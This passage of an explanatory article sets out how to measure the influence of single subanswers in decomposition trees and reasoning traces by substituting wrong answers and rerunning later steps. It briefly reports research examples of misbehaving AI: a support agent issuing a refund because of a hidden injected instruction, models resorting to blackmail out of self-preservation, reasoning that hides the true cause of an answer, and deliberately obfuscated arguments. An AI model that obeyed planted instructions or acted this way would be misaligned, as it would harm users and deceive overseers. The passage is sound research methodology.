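# Counterfactual substitution of subanswers in decomposition trees

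## Decomposition trees, subanswers and three kinds of error

Counterfactual substitution measures how much one part of a piece of reasoning affects its conclusion. An experimenter starts with a question that a language model (or a group of people) has answered by breaking it into smaller questions. The experimenter then replaces one of the smaller answers with a wrong one, redoes the work that depended on it, and checks whether the final answer changes. The method operates on a structure called a decomposition tree.

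The root of a decomposition tree holds the question somebody wants answered. A solver splits it into subquestions, splits those again if they are still too hard, and stops at questions easy enough to answer directly. It then uses the answers at each level to answer the questions above them. Each question together with its answer is a node. The answer at any node below the root is a subanswer, the node that uses it directly is its parent, and all the nodes above it on the path to the root are its ancestors. For example, to find 47 × 36, a solver can find 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get the root answer, 1,692. The root step only adds the two subanswers, so if one of them is off by ten, the root answer will be off by ten too.

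### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the idea that hard thinking in general might be broken down this way. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page by a research non-profit, describes it as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and offers a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself who work so fast that their answers seem instant. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. The problem is to work out which questions you still couldn't answer.

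Ought (2018) described a working version in a talk. Each subquestion goes to a different person in a separate workspace. That person sees only the question and the answers to any further subquestions they ask. Each person is limited to perhaps 15 minutes, so nobody develops an understanding of the problem that isn't in the written record.

The motive was to supervise AI. Ordinary training rewards a system for its outputs without observing the process behind them, so a supervisor cannot easily tell whether the system is working on the intended task. If the process consists of small written steps that people would endorse, the supervisor can inspect them. This guarantees nothing, according to the talk, which did not settle how much cognitive work can be decomposed. A problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook is a hard case, because a reader normally prepares for it by absorbing concepts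 over many easier problems.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the same structure into a training method. A human expert splits a question, copies of the AI system answer the subquestions, the expert combines the subanswers, and the system learns to predict the combined result. This would provide a training signal for tasks like setting economic policy, where no single person can judge the result. The experiments used five toy algorithmic problems and a hand-coded program in place of the human expert, so they don't show whether people can split up messy real questions.

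In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat decomposition as one way to get a better training signal for work that people are bad at judging. They doubt that existing protocols suffice, because the uncertainties in the parts may be correlated and those protocols have no good way of combining correlated evidence.

### The cost of having many nodes

Each node in a decomposition tree is a small step that a supervisor can check, but also one that the solver can get wrong. Suppose each of N nodes is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and any wrong node makes the root answer wrong. Then the root answer is right only if all N nodes are right, which happens with probability (1−e)^N. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive this formula for a chain of N steps under the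 same assumptions. If each node has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the root answer is right 37 percent of the time in a tree of 100 nodes and less than 1 percent of the time in a tree of 500.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task into separate model calls, one per step, which makes every call a possible point of failure. To guard against errors, they sampled answers at each step until one led the others by a set margin of votes. With this method, their system completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. They deliberately chose a task that tolerates no errors, and they acknowledge the objection that large real tasks might tolerate a few.

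Of the two assumptions, independence is false but fairly harmless. In the linear reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses, a step is wrong 3.1 percent of the time after a correct step and 8.9 percent of the time after a wrong one. Errors therefore cluster, which leaves slightly more traces with no errors than independent errors would at the same overall rate. If each step depends only on the one before, a 100-step trace has about a 4.3 percent chance of containing no error, against 3.5 percent if errors were independent.

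The assumption that any wrong node ruins the root matters far more, and it sometimes holds. In a multi-step experiment, EleutherAI found that a single mistaken step often carried through to the final answer. A hostile solver can also cause this deliberately. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which a debater splits a problem so that exactly one subanswer is wrong and neither side can feasibly work out which.

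But suppose only ten of the 100 nodes could spoil the root. At the same 1 percent error rate, the root answer would then be right about 90 percent of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. It reports that only about 9 percent of tokens depend much on distant context, so a formula that gives every token full weight overestimates the chance of error. The paper synthesizes other people's results, nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark, and tokens are very different from nodes. It therefore makes the idea plausible but doesn't provide a number that could be used for a tree.

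### Fatal, recoverable and inconsequential errors

A very small tree shows how a wrong subanswer can be harmless. The root question is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. It comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, in which Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into reasoning of this kind. The subquestions are when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004), so the root answer is yes.

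Suppose someone changes 1996 to 1998. The new date is wrong, but it still falls before 2004, so a model that uses it as given still answers "yes". This error is *inconsequential*, because the root answer stays right when every ancestor uses the wrong subanswer as given. Now suppose the new date is 2006. The subanswers then imply "no", and if the root answer becomes "no", the error is *fatal*. But the model that combines the two dates may draw on other information about the bands, reject the 2006 date and answer "yes" anyway. The error is then *recoverable*, because an ancestor corrected or bypassed a subanswer that would have made the root answer wrong if used as given.

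| Subanswer changed | Substitute | Answer the dates then imply | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Shins, 1996 | 1998 | yes | inconsequential |
| The Shins, 1996 | 2006 | no | fatal if the root answer becomes "no", recoverable if it stays "yes" |
| Paramore, 2004 | 2006 | yes | inconsequential |
| Paramore, 2004 | 1994 | no | fatal if the root answer becomes "no", recoverable if it stays "yes" |

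The same wrong year, 2006, is harmless for one band but could make the final answer wrong for the other. An error at the Shins node can also be of either kind, depending on the year substituted. The class of an error therefore depends on both the node and the substitute, so it makes little sense to ask whether the Shins node is "critical" without specifying which wrong years are possible. A solver that gets dates wrong by a year or two will never cause a harmful error here, but one that confuses The Shins with a younger band might.

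Whether an error with harmful implications is fatal or recoverable also depends on the ancestors, and it can differ between two runs of the same model. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) reports a case in which the merging step at the root corrected an error from the subproblems below. Liu and colleagues treat their reliability guarantee as a worst case, because a system that repairs errors later can succeed even when some steps are wrong.

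People don't seem especially good at catching bad subanswers when they act as the combiner. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave human raters questions that Gemini had split into subtasks, usually with the answers already filled in. On questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, committees of three raters were right 36.2 percent of the time without help and 21.8 percent of the time with the subtasks. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison is observational and the wrong answers Gemini gave when working alone may differ from the subanswers the raters saw. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if ready-made subanswers discourage doubt.

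All three classes presuppose that the subquestion was worth asking. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. A small model had to plan a search for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, and its first query was for his mother instead of his father. The search agent correctly returned Anne Livingstone, and every later lookup was also accurate, but the final answer was wrong. The error was in the decomposition, so an experimenter looking for a wrong subanswer will find none.

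### Changing a subanswer versus watching one

We can work out by hand how a wrong subanswer would affect a tree with two dates. In a tree of several hundred nodes, where a language model combines the answers at each level, it is more practical to test the effect. The experimenter records a complete run, replaces one subanswer with a wrong one, recomputes its ancestors and compares the new root answer with the old.

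Wrong subanswers and wrong root answers can occur together in ordinary runs because hard questions produce both. Checking for this correlation takes less work than substitution, but it doesn't show whether the subanswer affects the root answer. For example, suppose a model writes out subanswers and then ignores them. It gets everything right on 100 easy questions. On 100 hard ones, the subanswer and the root answer are each wrong half the time, independently of each other. Of the 50 runs with a wrong subanswer, 25 (50 percent) have a wrong root answer, compared with 25 of the 150 runs with a right subanswer (17 percent). The subanswer has no effect on the root answer despite this difference. Substitution would reveal this because the experimenter, rather than the difficulty of the question, determines which subanswers are wrong. It also lets the experimenter produce errors on demand at nodes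 that go wrong perhaps once in a hundred runs.

Most designs for such experiments come from research on *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it gives an answer. That reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached the answer. A model can settle on an answer because of a hint in the prompt and then write a plausible derivation that never mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that written reasoning can correlate closely with the answer even when the model answers straight from the prompt, so one has to disturb the reasoning to find out whether the model uses it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists standard tests, including demanding an answer with no reasoning, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, and inserting a mistake to see whether the answer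 changes. Counterfactual substitution applies the last of these tests to a tree.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, using arithmetic modulo 97, in which −1 becomes 96. A model could compute the final number from the middle expression or directly from the first one. Both methods give the same output on correct chains, so observation alone cannot show which one the model used. The researchers therefore replaced the 18 with a random number. When few of the training chains contained a corrupted middle step, the final number changed to match the replacement. Above a threshold of corruption, it mostly did not change, which means the models had learned to compute the answer without using the middle step they wrote.

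It can be hard to judge from the text of a reasoning step how much it matters. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in a chain of thought by letting the model continue many times from just before it and just after it. In one geometry problem, two steps with almost the same wording both raised the possibility that the model had made an error. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the other increased it from about 52 to about 94 percent. Language models that judged importance from the text did better than guessing from base rates, but fell well short of the best performance the measurements would have allowed.

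These results all come from linear traces, in which the model can see everything it has written so far. A tree can restrict what the model sees. In the "factored decomposition" of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then combines the subanswers in a final step. It sees the original question again in that step, though, so it could still answer the question about The Shins and Paramore from memory.

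## Replacing one subanswer and recomputing the tree

In the tree for 47 × 36, an experimenter can change the subanswer 282 to 292 and redo the addition by hand, which gives 1,702. The experiment needs more care when language models answer the questions, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

### The procedure

The experimenter first runs the solver normally and saves every prompt and answer. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, lists what a record must contain for a partial rerun of an agent's work to be informative. (An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine.) Besides inputs and outputs, the list includes which earlier steps each step used, any outside data that a tool read, the versions of the model and its software, and the source of the randomness behind every sampled answer.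 Saving the randomness adds no overhead if the designer plans for it, but it can't be done after the run.

The experimenter then discards every tree whose root answer is wrong, since a wrong subanswer can't make wrong an answer that already is. The subanswer at the chosen node should also be right, or the substitution will only replace one mistake with another. The questions that remain tend to be easier than average, and a model may notice a bad subanswer more easily on an easy question, so the results may not apply to questions the model gets wrong.

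Before replacing a subanswer, the experimenter reruns the chosen node's ancestors with the recorded subanswer in place and counts how often the root answer changes. This gives the baseline flip rate. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a similar control into a benchmark for agents, although they were mostly trying to repair failed runs rather than spoil good ones. They restored a simulated retailer's back office to its state just before a given step, replaced the agent's action there, and let the agent continue five times. They repeated this with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

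Their data show why the control is necessary. They started with 143 candidate runs. They kept a failed run only if at most 20 percent of its placebo continuations succeeded, and a successful run only if at least 80 percent did. Forty of the 143 didn't qualify, even though every failure among them had already recurred at least once when the agent retried the task from the start.

The experimenter then inserts a wrong answer, which might come from a simple rule, another model or the solver's past mistakes. The experimenter reruns the ancestors from the parent up to the root and scores the new root answer. It is best to score it with a fixed rule, such as an exact match with the known answer. If a language model scores the answer, its inconsistency affects the measurement, as Shah (2026) warns in *Causal Agent Replay*.

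The experimenter also needs a reference answer, which is the root answer that would follow if every ancestor used the substitute as given. When the ancestors only add or compare, a few lines of code can compute it. When they require judgement, the experimenter can put their questions to a person or a fresh model, removing identifying details so that neither can answer from memories of The Shins. For example, the question might become "Band A formed in 2006 and band B in 2004. Did A form first?" In a deep tree, the experimenter has to do this level by level, using each result as an input to the question above. Some substitutes won't determine an answer to the question above them, and the experimenter should count those trials separately.

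```
for each question:
    tree = solve(question), saving every prompt, answer and random state
    if the root answer is wrong: go to the next question

    for each node k under test:
        repeat n times:                      # baseline
            root = rerun(k, recorded answer)
            save whether root is right

        s = a wrong answer to the question at k
        reference = root answer if every ancestor uses s as given

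        repeat n times:                      # substitution
            root = rerun(k, s)
            save class(reference, root)      # see the table

rerun(k, answer):
    for each ancestor p of k, from the parent up to the root:
        inputs = recorded subanswers of p, with the new answer
                 in place of the old one on the path from k
        answer = combine(question at p, inputs)
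    return answer
```

| Reference answer | New root answer | Class of the error |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | inconsequential |
| wrong | wrong | fatal |
| wrong | right | recoverable |
| right | wrong | none of the three |

In the bottom row, the root answer is wrong even though it would have been right if the substitute had been used as given. At least one ancestor made an error, either by chance or because of the strange subanswer. If such cases are no more common than baseline flips, chance is enough to explain them. A root answer can also be wrong without matching the reference answer, for example if the addition above came out as 1,712. That still counts as fatal, but it should be tallied separately because the wrong subanswer didn't simply pass upwards.

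Chance affects the other rows as well. Suppose the reference answer is wrong, and the root answer is wrong in 30 of 100 reruns with the substitute and in 8 of 100 without it. The substitute adds about 22 failures per 100 reruns, but nobody can tell which of the 30 failures it caused. Classifying single reruns works only if the baseline flip rate is close to zero. Otherwise, the result to report is the difference between the two rates.

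### What to hold fixed

In a strict tree, each node receives only its own question and the answers to its subquestions. A changed subanswer can then affect the root only through its ancestors, so the experimenter reruns those and leaves every other subanswer as recorded. For example, a tree that splits each question into three, down to four levels below the root, has 121 nodes, but replacing an answer at the bottom means rerunning only four. Each ancestor repeats only its combining step, because its question was split before it received any subanswers.

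In many solvers, later subquestions depend on earlier subanswers. In the factored decomposition of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, for example, a subquestion can refer to the answer to an earlier one, and the model rewrites its list of open subquestions as answers arrive. If an early subanswer changes, the later subquestions that include it have to change too, so when the researchers put a mistake into one step, they had the model regenerate everything after it.

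Keeping the old subquestions after replacing a subanswer could give badly misleading results. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a search agent that had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent retrieved a passage naming Linda Lingle as the governor, then searched for Lingle's party. If an experimenter replaced Lingle with a different politician but kept the recorded follow-up question about Lingle, the agent would still find the right party, and a potentially fatal error would look recoverable.

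The same researchers measured how common such dependence is. They deleted one retrieved document at a time, kept everything before it and reran everything after it, for a total of 23,322 observations. In 35.7 percent of cases, the document had helped the search even though it didn't help a model that read it alone with the original question. Some of that is probably noise, because the researchers counted any net benefit as help, however small, and the agent's runs may not have been perfectly repeatable. The agent always chose its most likely next token, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee identical results. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) works with linear reasoning traces, replacing a step with a corrupted one and also having the model regenerate what follows.

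A model that is allowed to continue may also write the removed content again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to intervene to keep a sentence's content out of a reasoning trace. In a scenario where models resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions. Planning statements were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects. In a tree, an ancestor that can ask new subquestions may likewise repeat the question whose answer was replaced and get the right answer. An experimenter should allow this to learn how the real system behaves, but has to block it to learn what happens when the right answer is unavailable.

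Even a carefully saved run may not replay as intended. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed program continue from it, with no language model involved. When all five copies started from the same random seed, they always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

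The saved states had omitted the current position in the random number stream, and restoring it removed every disagreement. Comparing reruns only with each other would have missed the fault, and so would comparing final scores, which never differed. The useful check is to compare an unedited rerun with the original step by step.

### Total and direct effects

Rerunning the ancestors gives them a new input and also redraws their random choices. Mahale defines three quantities that handle these two changes in different ways. Let Y be the score of the root answer (1 for right and 0 for wrong), y its score in the recorded run, and k the node whose answer is replaced. E stands for the average over repeated trials.

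- Total effect with fresh randomness: T_fresh(k) = E[Y | new answer at k, later steps sampled afresh] − y
- Total effect with the original randomness: T_reused(k) = E[Y | new answer at k, later steps sampled with the recorded randomness] − y
- Direct effect: D(k) = E[Y | new answer at k, later steps pinned to their recorded answers] − y

The step that produces the root answer still runs when we measure the direct effect D, because otherwise the root answer couldn't change. The difference T_reused − D is the part of the effect that passes through later steps.

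Most published experiments use fresh randomness. For instance, *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and resamples all the later steps. This shows what tends to happen when that step goes wrong. Reusing the original randomness addresses the narrower question of what would have happened in one particular run.

The direct effect is rarely informative in a strict tree. A node two or more levels below the root can affect the root only through its parent, so holding the parent's answer fixed makes the direct effect zero by construction. The direct effect is useful when an answer can reach the root by several routes, such as when it appears both in later subquestions and in the input to the final step.

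### Mahale's four-step chain

Mahale compares the three quantities on a tiny artificial chain whose workings are fully known. Each step outputs 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 1 stands for a retrieval and is also a coin flip, but this one matters. Step 3 stands for a tool call that acts on the retrieval: it copies step 1 with probability q = 0.9 and outputs the opposite otherwise. With a₁ and a₃ for the outputs of steps 1 and 3, the final score is

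Y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃, where w = 0.5.

In the recorded run the four outputs were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the score was 1. Mahale then redraws one step at a time from its usual distribution, which isn't quite the same as inserting a chosen wrong answer.

Step 0 does nothing, but redrawing it with fresh randomness means sampling steps 1, 2 and 3 again as well. Step 1 is again a coin flip that averages 0.5, and step 3 also averages 0.5. The score therefore averages 0.5, which is 0.50 below the recorded score. Redrawing step 1, the decisive step, gives the same average, so both steps score −0.50. Mahale proves that their effects are equal on every run of this chain.

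With the original randomness, redrawing step 0 leaves steps 1 and 3 at 1, so the effect is 0. Redrawing step 1 changes it to 0 half the time, and step 3 changes with it, because the random number at step 3 in the recorded run made it copy step 1. The score averages 0.5, so the effect is −0.50. If we hold step 3 at 1 while redrawing step 1, the score averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 is the indirect effect through step 3.

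| Step | Role | Direct effect | T_reused | T_fresh | T_fresh with baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inert | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | decisive retrieval | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 2 | inert | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | acts on the retrieval | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The last column, which is not from Mahale, adds the kind of control that Canale and Soulis use. The control keeps the recorded output at a step and resamples everything after it, and the effect is measured relative to the control's average score instead of the recorded score. For step 0, the control also averages 0.5, so the effect is 0. For step 1, the control keeps the retrieval at 1 and averages 0.95, so the effect is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45. The control is therefore enough to separate the decisive step from the inert ones in this example, without any need to save random numbers.

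A strict tree avoids part of the problem. Step 0 looks harmful only because redrawing it also redraws step 1. If the two steps were subanswers on separate branches, replacing one would leave the other as recorded.

Inserting a wrong answer would also give larger effects than redrawing, since a redraw of step 1 returns the old output half the time. Setting step 1 to 0 gives a T_reused of −1, compared with −0.50 for a redraw.

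#### When a zero hides a decisive step

Reusing the randomness can hide a direct effect. On about one run in ten, the random number at step 3 makes it output the opposite of step 1. If we reuse that number, the two steps disagree whatever step 1 outputs, so one is always 1, the other is always 0, and the score is always 0.5. Changing the retrieval then has a total effect of exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size.

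More reruns won't reveal the retrieval's effect, because its direct effect on the score and its effect through step 3 are both real but cancel out. Mahale ran the estimator on 300 recorded runs, and it returned zero for the retrieval on all 18 runs of this kind. The cancellation is exact only because the two weights are equal, and it never happened at the five other values of w that Mahale tried. Partial cancellation is easier to imagine in real systems. Mahale's example is a retrieved document that supports approval but also causes a later check to raise a flag.

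Subtracting a baseline under fresh randomness also avoids this problem. It averages over runs where step 3 copies and runs where it doesn't, so the retrieval's effect has a magnitude of 0.45 on every run. The drawback is that this average describes runs like the recorded one, while someone investigating a single decision may care only about that decision.

A measured effect of zero can also mean that the new subanswer is the same as the old one. If q = 1, step 3 always copies step 1, so redrawing step 3 returns the same output. Inserting a wrong answer avoids this. A small effect may also go undetected when the number of reruns is limited. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tries alternative actions at each decision point in a text-based environment, therefore treats a zero as "indistinguishable from the factual action at the achieved sampling resolution".

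### Reusing randomness in a language model

In the four-step chain, reusing the randomness means storing a few numbers. A language model, however, makes a random choice for every token. Reusing the same seed isn't enough, because a prompt of a different length can change which random number goes with which token.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, avoid this by sampling differently. For each possible next token, the sampler adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the model's probability for that token. It then picks the token with the highest total. The results follow the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the noise is separate from the model's probabilities, so an experimenter can apply the same noise to new ones. The experimenter can recreate the noise by saving the state of the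 random number generator at each position.

As an example, they imagine a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest afresh, the model might thank the user for asking instead. If they reuse the original noise, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same technique to replay recorded noise on a changed prompt. When nobody saved the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to infer values that could have produced the text, though they may differ from the original ones.

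Sharing noise doesn't keep two runs picking the same tokens for long if their probabilities differ. Mahale studied another common sampler, which lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number lands. A small change near the start of the line shifts every boundary after it. With 32 tokens and about 18 percent of the probability moved between tokens, two runs sharing a random number picked the same token 41 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the best possible method. With 100,000 tokens, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary, agreement under the shared number fell below 1 percent in one test.

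These probabilities were synthetic, and a real model may diverge less at most positions. But even 82 percent agreement per token would give only about a 14 percent chance of matching ten tokens in a row.

Running a model on a company's servers adds more randomness. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt produced 80 different texts because the load on the servers varied. All were run at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely token. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also caution that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models. For most trees, fresh randomness with a baseline is therefore the practical choice, and the experimenter should check that unedited reruns give the same spread of results as ordinary runs.

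### Shah's point-of-commitment rule

Shah also uses fresh randomness to find the step that caused an agent to fail. The method keeps the recorded steps before a given step, lets the agent choose again at that step, and runs it forward K times. The effect of the step is the difference between the share of bad outcomes in these reruns and the recorded outcome. Shah reports it with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. The new choice comes from the same model in the same situation, not from an inserted error, so the method measures how much the outcome depends on a choice that could easily have gone differently.

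This has the same problem as step 0 in Mahale's chain. An early step looks important because redoing it means redoing every step after it. Shah solves this by picking the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which is the last point where choosing again can still rescue the run. In one example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The rule picks the decision to refund, because the later steps only carry it out.

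Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and it selected step 3 every time. Mahale's measure, the largest total effect with reused randomness, selected step 1 on 52 of those runs. The rule selects step 3 because it comes last and has a statistically significant effect, however small. Step 3 fails to copy the retrieval one time in ten, so redrawing it changes the score often enough to reach significance. Mahale's measure selects the step with the largest effect regardless of order, and that step is usually the retrieval. The two methods probably agree on the other eight runs because the retrieval has an effect of exactly zero there, which leaves step 3 with the largest effect.

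Mahale doesn't consider either result wrong. Shah's rule finds the point where the outcome became inevitable, while the largest effect identifies the step whose own output made the difference. Someone looking for dangerous subanswers in a tree needs to find that step.

Shah's rule is also sensitive to the number of reruns. With ten redraws of step 3, there is a 35 percent chance that none changes the step's output, in which case the rule falls back on an earlier step. But with enough reruns, even a root step that errs once in a thousand runs would have an effect distinguishable from zero, and the rule would pick it. The rule is also harder to apply to trees, because nodes on separate branches have no natural order and "latest" makes sense only along a single path to the root.

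### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

All of these measures let the remaining steps run or hold them fixed. Skipping those steps and making the model answer immediately takes less compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this with letting the model continue, and found that the choice of method changes which parts of a chain of thought seem important.

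They used an open model with 14 billion parameters and ten mathematics problems that it solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace, averaging 144 sentences. To measure *forced-answer importance*, they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it state a final answer 100 times. They then compared the distributions of answers just before and just after the sentence using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

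To measure *counterfactual importance*, they let the model reason to the end, 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a new sentence there. A new sentence that means the same as the old one reveals little, so they kept only the continuations where the meaning differed. In symbols, for a sentence S,

importance(S) = KL[p(answer | a sentence with a different meaning) ‖ p(answer | S)].

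Calculations were the most important kind of sentence when the model had to answer immediately. When it could continue, plans and expressions of doubt (such as "Wait...") mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. An intuitive explanation is that the model needs the number from a calculation if it must answer immediately, but if it can continue and has already settled on a plan, it will usually redo a calculation that someone removes. The plan matters more in that case because it determines which calculations follow.

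One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Letting the model continue from there greatly increased its chance of being right. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

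The low scores for calculations are somewhat uncertain. The researchers note that the estimate becomes unreliable when few continuations, say fewer than ten, contain a sentence with a different meaning. Calculations are among the sentences for which the model most often writes the same thing again.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied a version of the forced-answer test to lists of subquestions. They cut each list short and asked the model for its final answer immediately. In a tree, this would show how well the root step can answer from the subanswers it has so far, but not what the missing nodes would have contributed.

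Rerunning the ancestors fixes that, but in a strict tree it still leaves out most of the planning, which happens when a node splits its question. Substituting a subanswer keeps every split as recorded, so it measures how much an answer matters under a fixed plan. A low share of fatal errors therefore doesn't mean that the plan is sound, as the failed search for Hugh Montgomerie's grandmother showed. To measure the influence of a split, an experimenter has to replace the subquestions, answer the new ones from scratch, and rerun the ancestors.

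## Choosing the wrong answer to insert

The choice of which wrong answer to insert can matter more than the choice of which node to change. Suppose the question is whether The Shins (1996) formed before Paramore (2004), and assume that the root step uses whatever dates it receives. Asked many times when The Shins formed, the solver gives 20 wrong answers: 1997 eleven times, 1998 six times, 2001 twice and 2006 once. Only 2006 makes the root answer wrong, so 5 percent of this solver's errors at this node lead to a wrong root answer.

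Shifting the year by one would give an influence of zero. Picking a wrong year at random between 1980 and 2019 would give 41 percent, because 16 of the 39 wrong years are 2004 or later. Inserting 2006 every time would give 100 percent. In symbols, the influence of node k is

I(k) = Σ P(s) × P(root answer wrong | s inserted at k),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers s, and P(s) is the share of trials that use s. The second factor depends on the tree, but the experimenter chooses the first. To predict how often a working tree will fail, P(s) should match how often the solver itself gives the answer s when it gets node k wrong. If e(k) is the node's error rate, then e(k) × I(k) is the chance that the node errs and spoils a root answer that would otherwise have been right. Other substitutes can still be useful, but they answer different questions.

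### What each substitute measures

| What replaces the subanswer | What the effect on the root answer measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | whether the ancestors can manage without the subanswer |
| Filler, such as a row of dots | the same, when the parent can see that an answer is missing |
| "No" for "yes", or the reverse | the effect of the only wrong answer available |
| A number shifted by a set amount | the effect of errors of that size |
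| A mistake written by a model on request | the effect of errors that the writing model finds plausible |
| A wrong answer from the solver's own repeated samples | the effect of the errors the solver makes |
| The correct answer, where the recorded one was wrong | whether this error kept the root answer wrong |

Deletion and filler are the easiest to apply, but they reveal little about the effect of wrong answers. A parent may work out a missing subanswer but simply use a wrong one. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared the two cases in linear reasoning. They altered partial solutions to school mathematics problems in one of five ways and asked 13 models to finish them, using 100 problems for each alteration.

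A miscalculated number lowered average accuracy by 18 percentage points, but missing steps lowered it by only 2. Changing the units lowered it by 9 points, although many of the questions didn't specify a unit, so some of those answers may have been acceptable. A false equation attributed to the problem's author reduced accuracy by 3 points, and irrelevant additions reduced it by 0.4. The effects also depended on the model. Ministral 3B, the smallest, lost 58 points with a miscalculated number and 15 with missing steps, while GPT-5.2 lost 7 and 0.

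Strange substitutes can also cause confusion that a tree's own errors might never produce. In one problem, a person adds five squats a day, and the correct answer is 45. Aravindan and Kejriwal left the correct working in place and added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use this equation, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself kept growing, and answered 60.

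Deletion may also fail to separate important steps from unimportant ones. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tested several changes to single steps of a reasoning chain, including deleting them, replacing them with filler and paraphrasing them. The outcomes were highly correlated, even though a paraphrase keeps a step's content. The paper attributes this to redundancy in reasoning chains, which lets a model recover the answer from the remaining steps. Deletion probably has larger effects in a strict tree, where the parent sees only its own question and subanswers.

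Resampling a node without requiring a wrong answer measures how much that step changes the model's chances of success. Du and colleagues call this the step's "advantage" and distinguish it from whether the answer depends on the step. In their example, a model is good enough at evaluating a Boolean expression (a combination of true and false values) to get the right answer when it resumes from any step. No step then has much advantage, but inserting a wrong value at one of them might still change the result.

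### When deleted content comes back

Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's *resilience* by the number of interventions needed to keep its content out of a reasoning trace. After removing the sentence, they search the model's continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they move to that sentence and resample from there. The score is the number of rounds the content survives, up to a set maximum.

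They then measure the sentence's importance using only the continuations in which its content never reappears. The larger effects of planning statements in the blackmail scenario appeared only under this stricter measure, which put the effect of self-preservation statements near zero (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). With a single intervention, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

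A weakness of the stricter measure is that continuations without the content may be unusual in other ways. For instance, the model may have taken a different approach altogether, and that could have changed the outcome. In a tree, the experimenter can avoid this selection effect by intercepting the repeated subquestion and returning the same substitute each time.

### The size and position of an error

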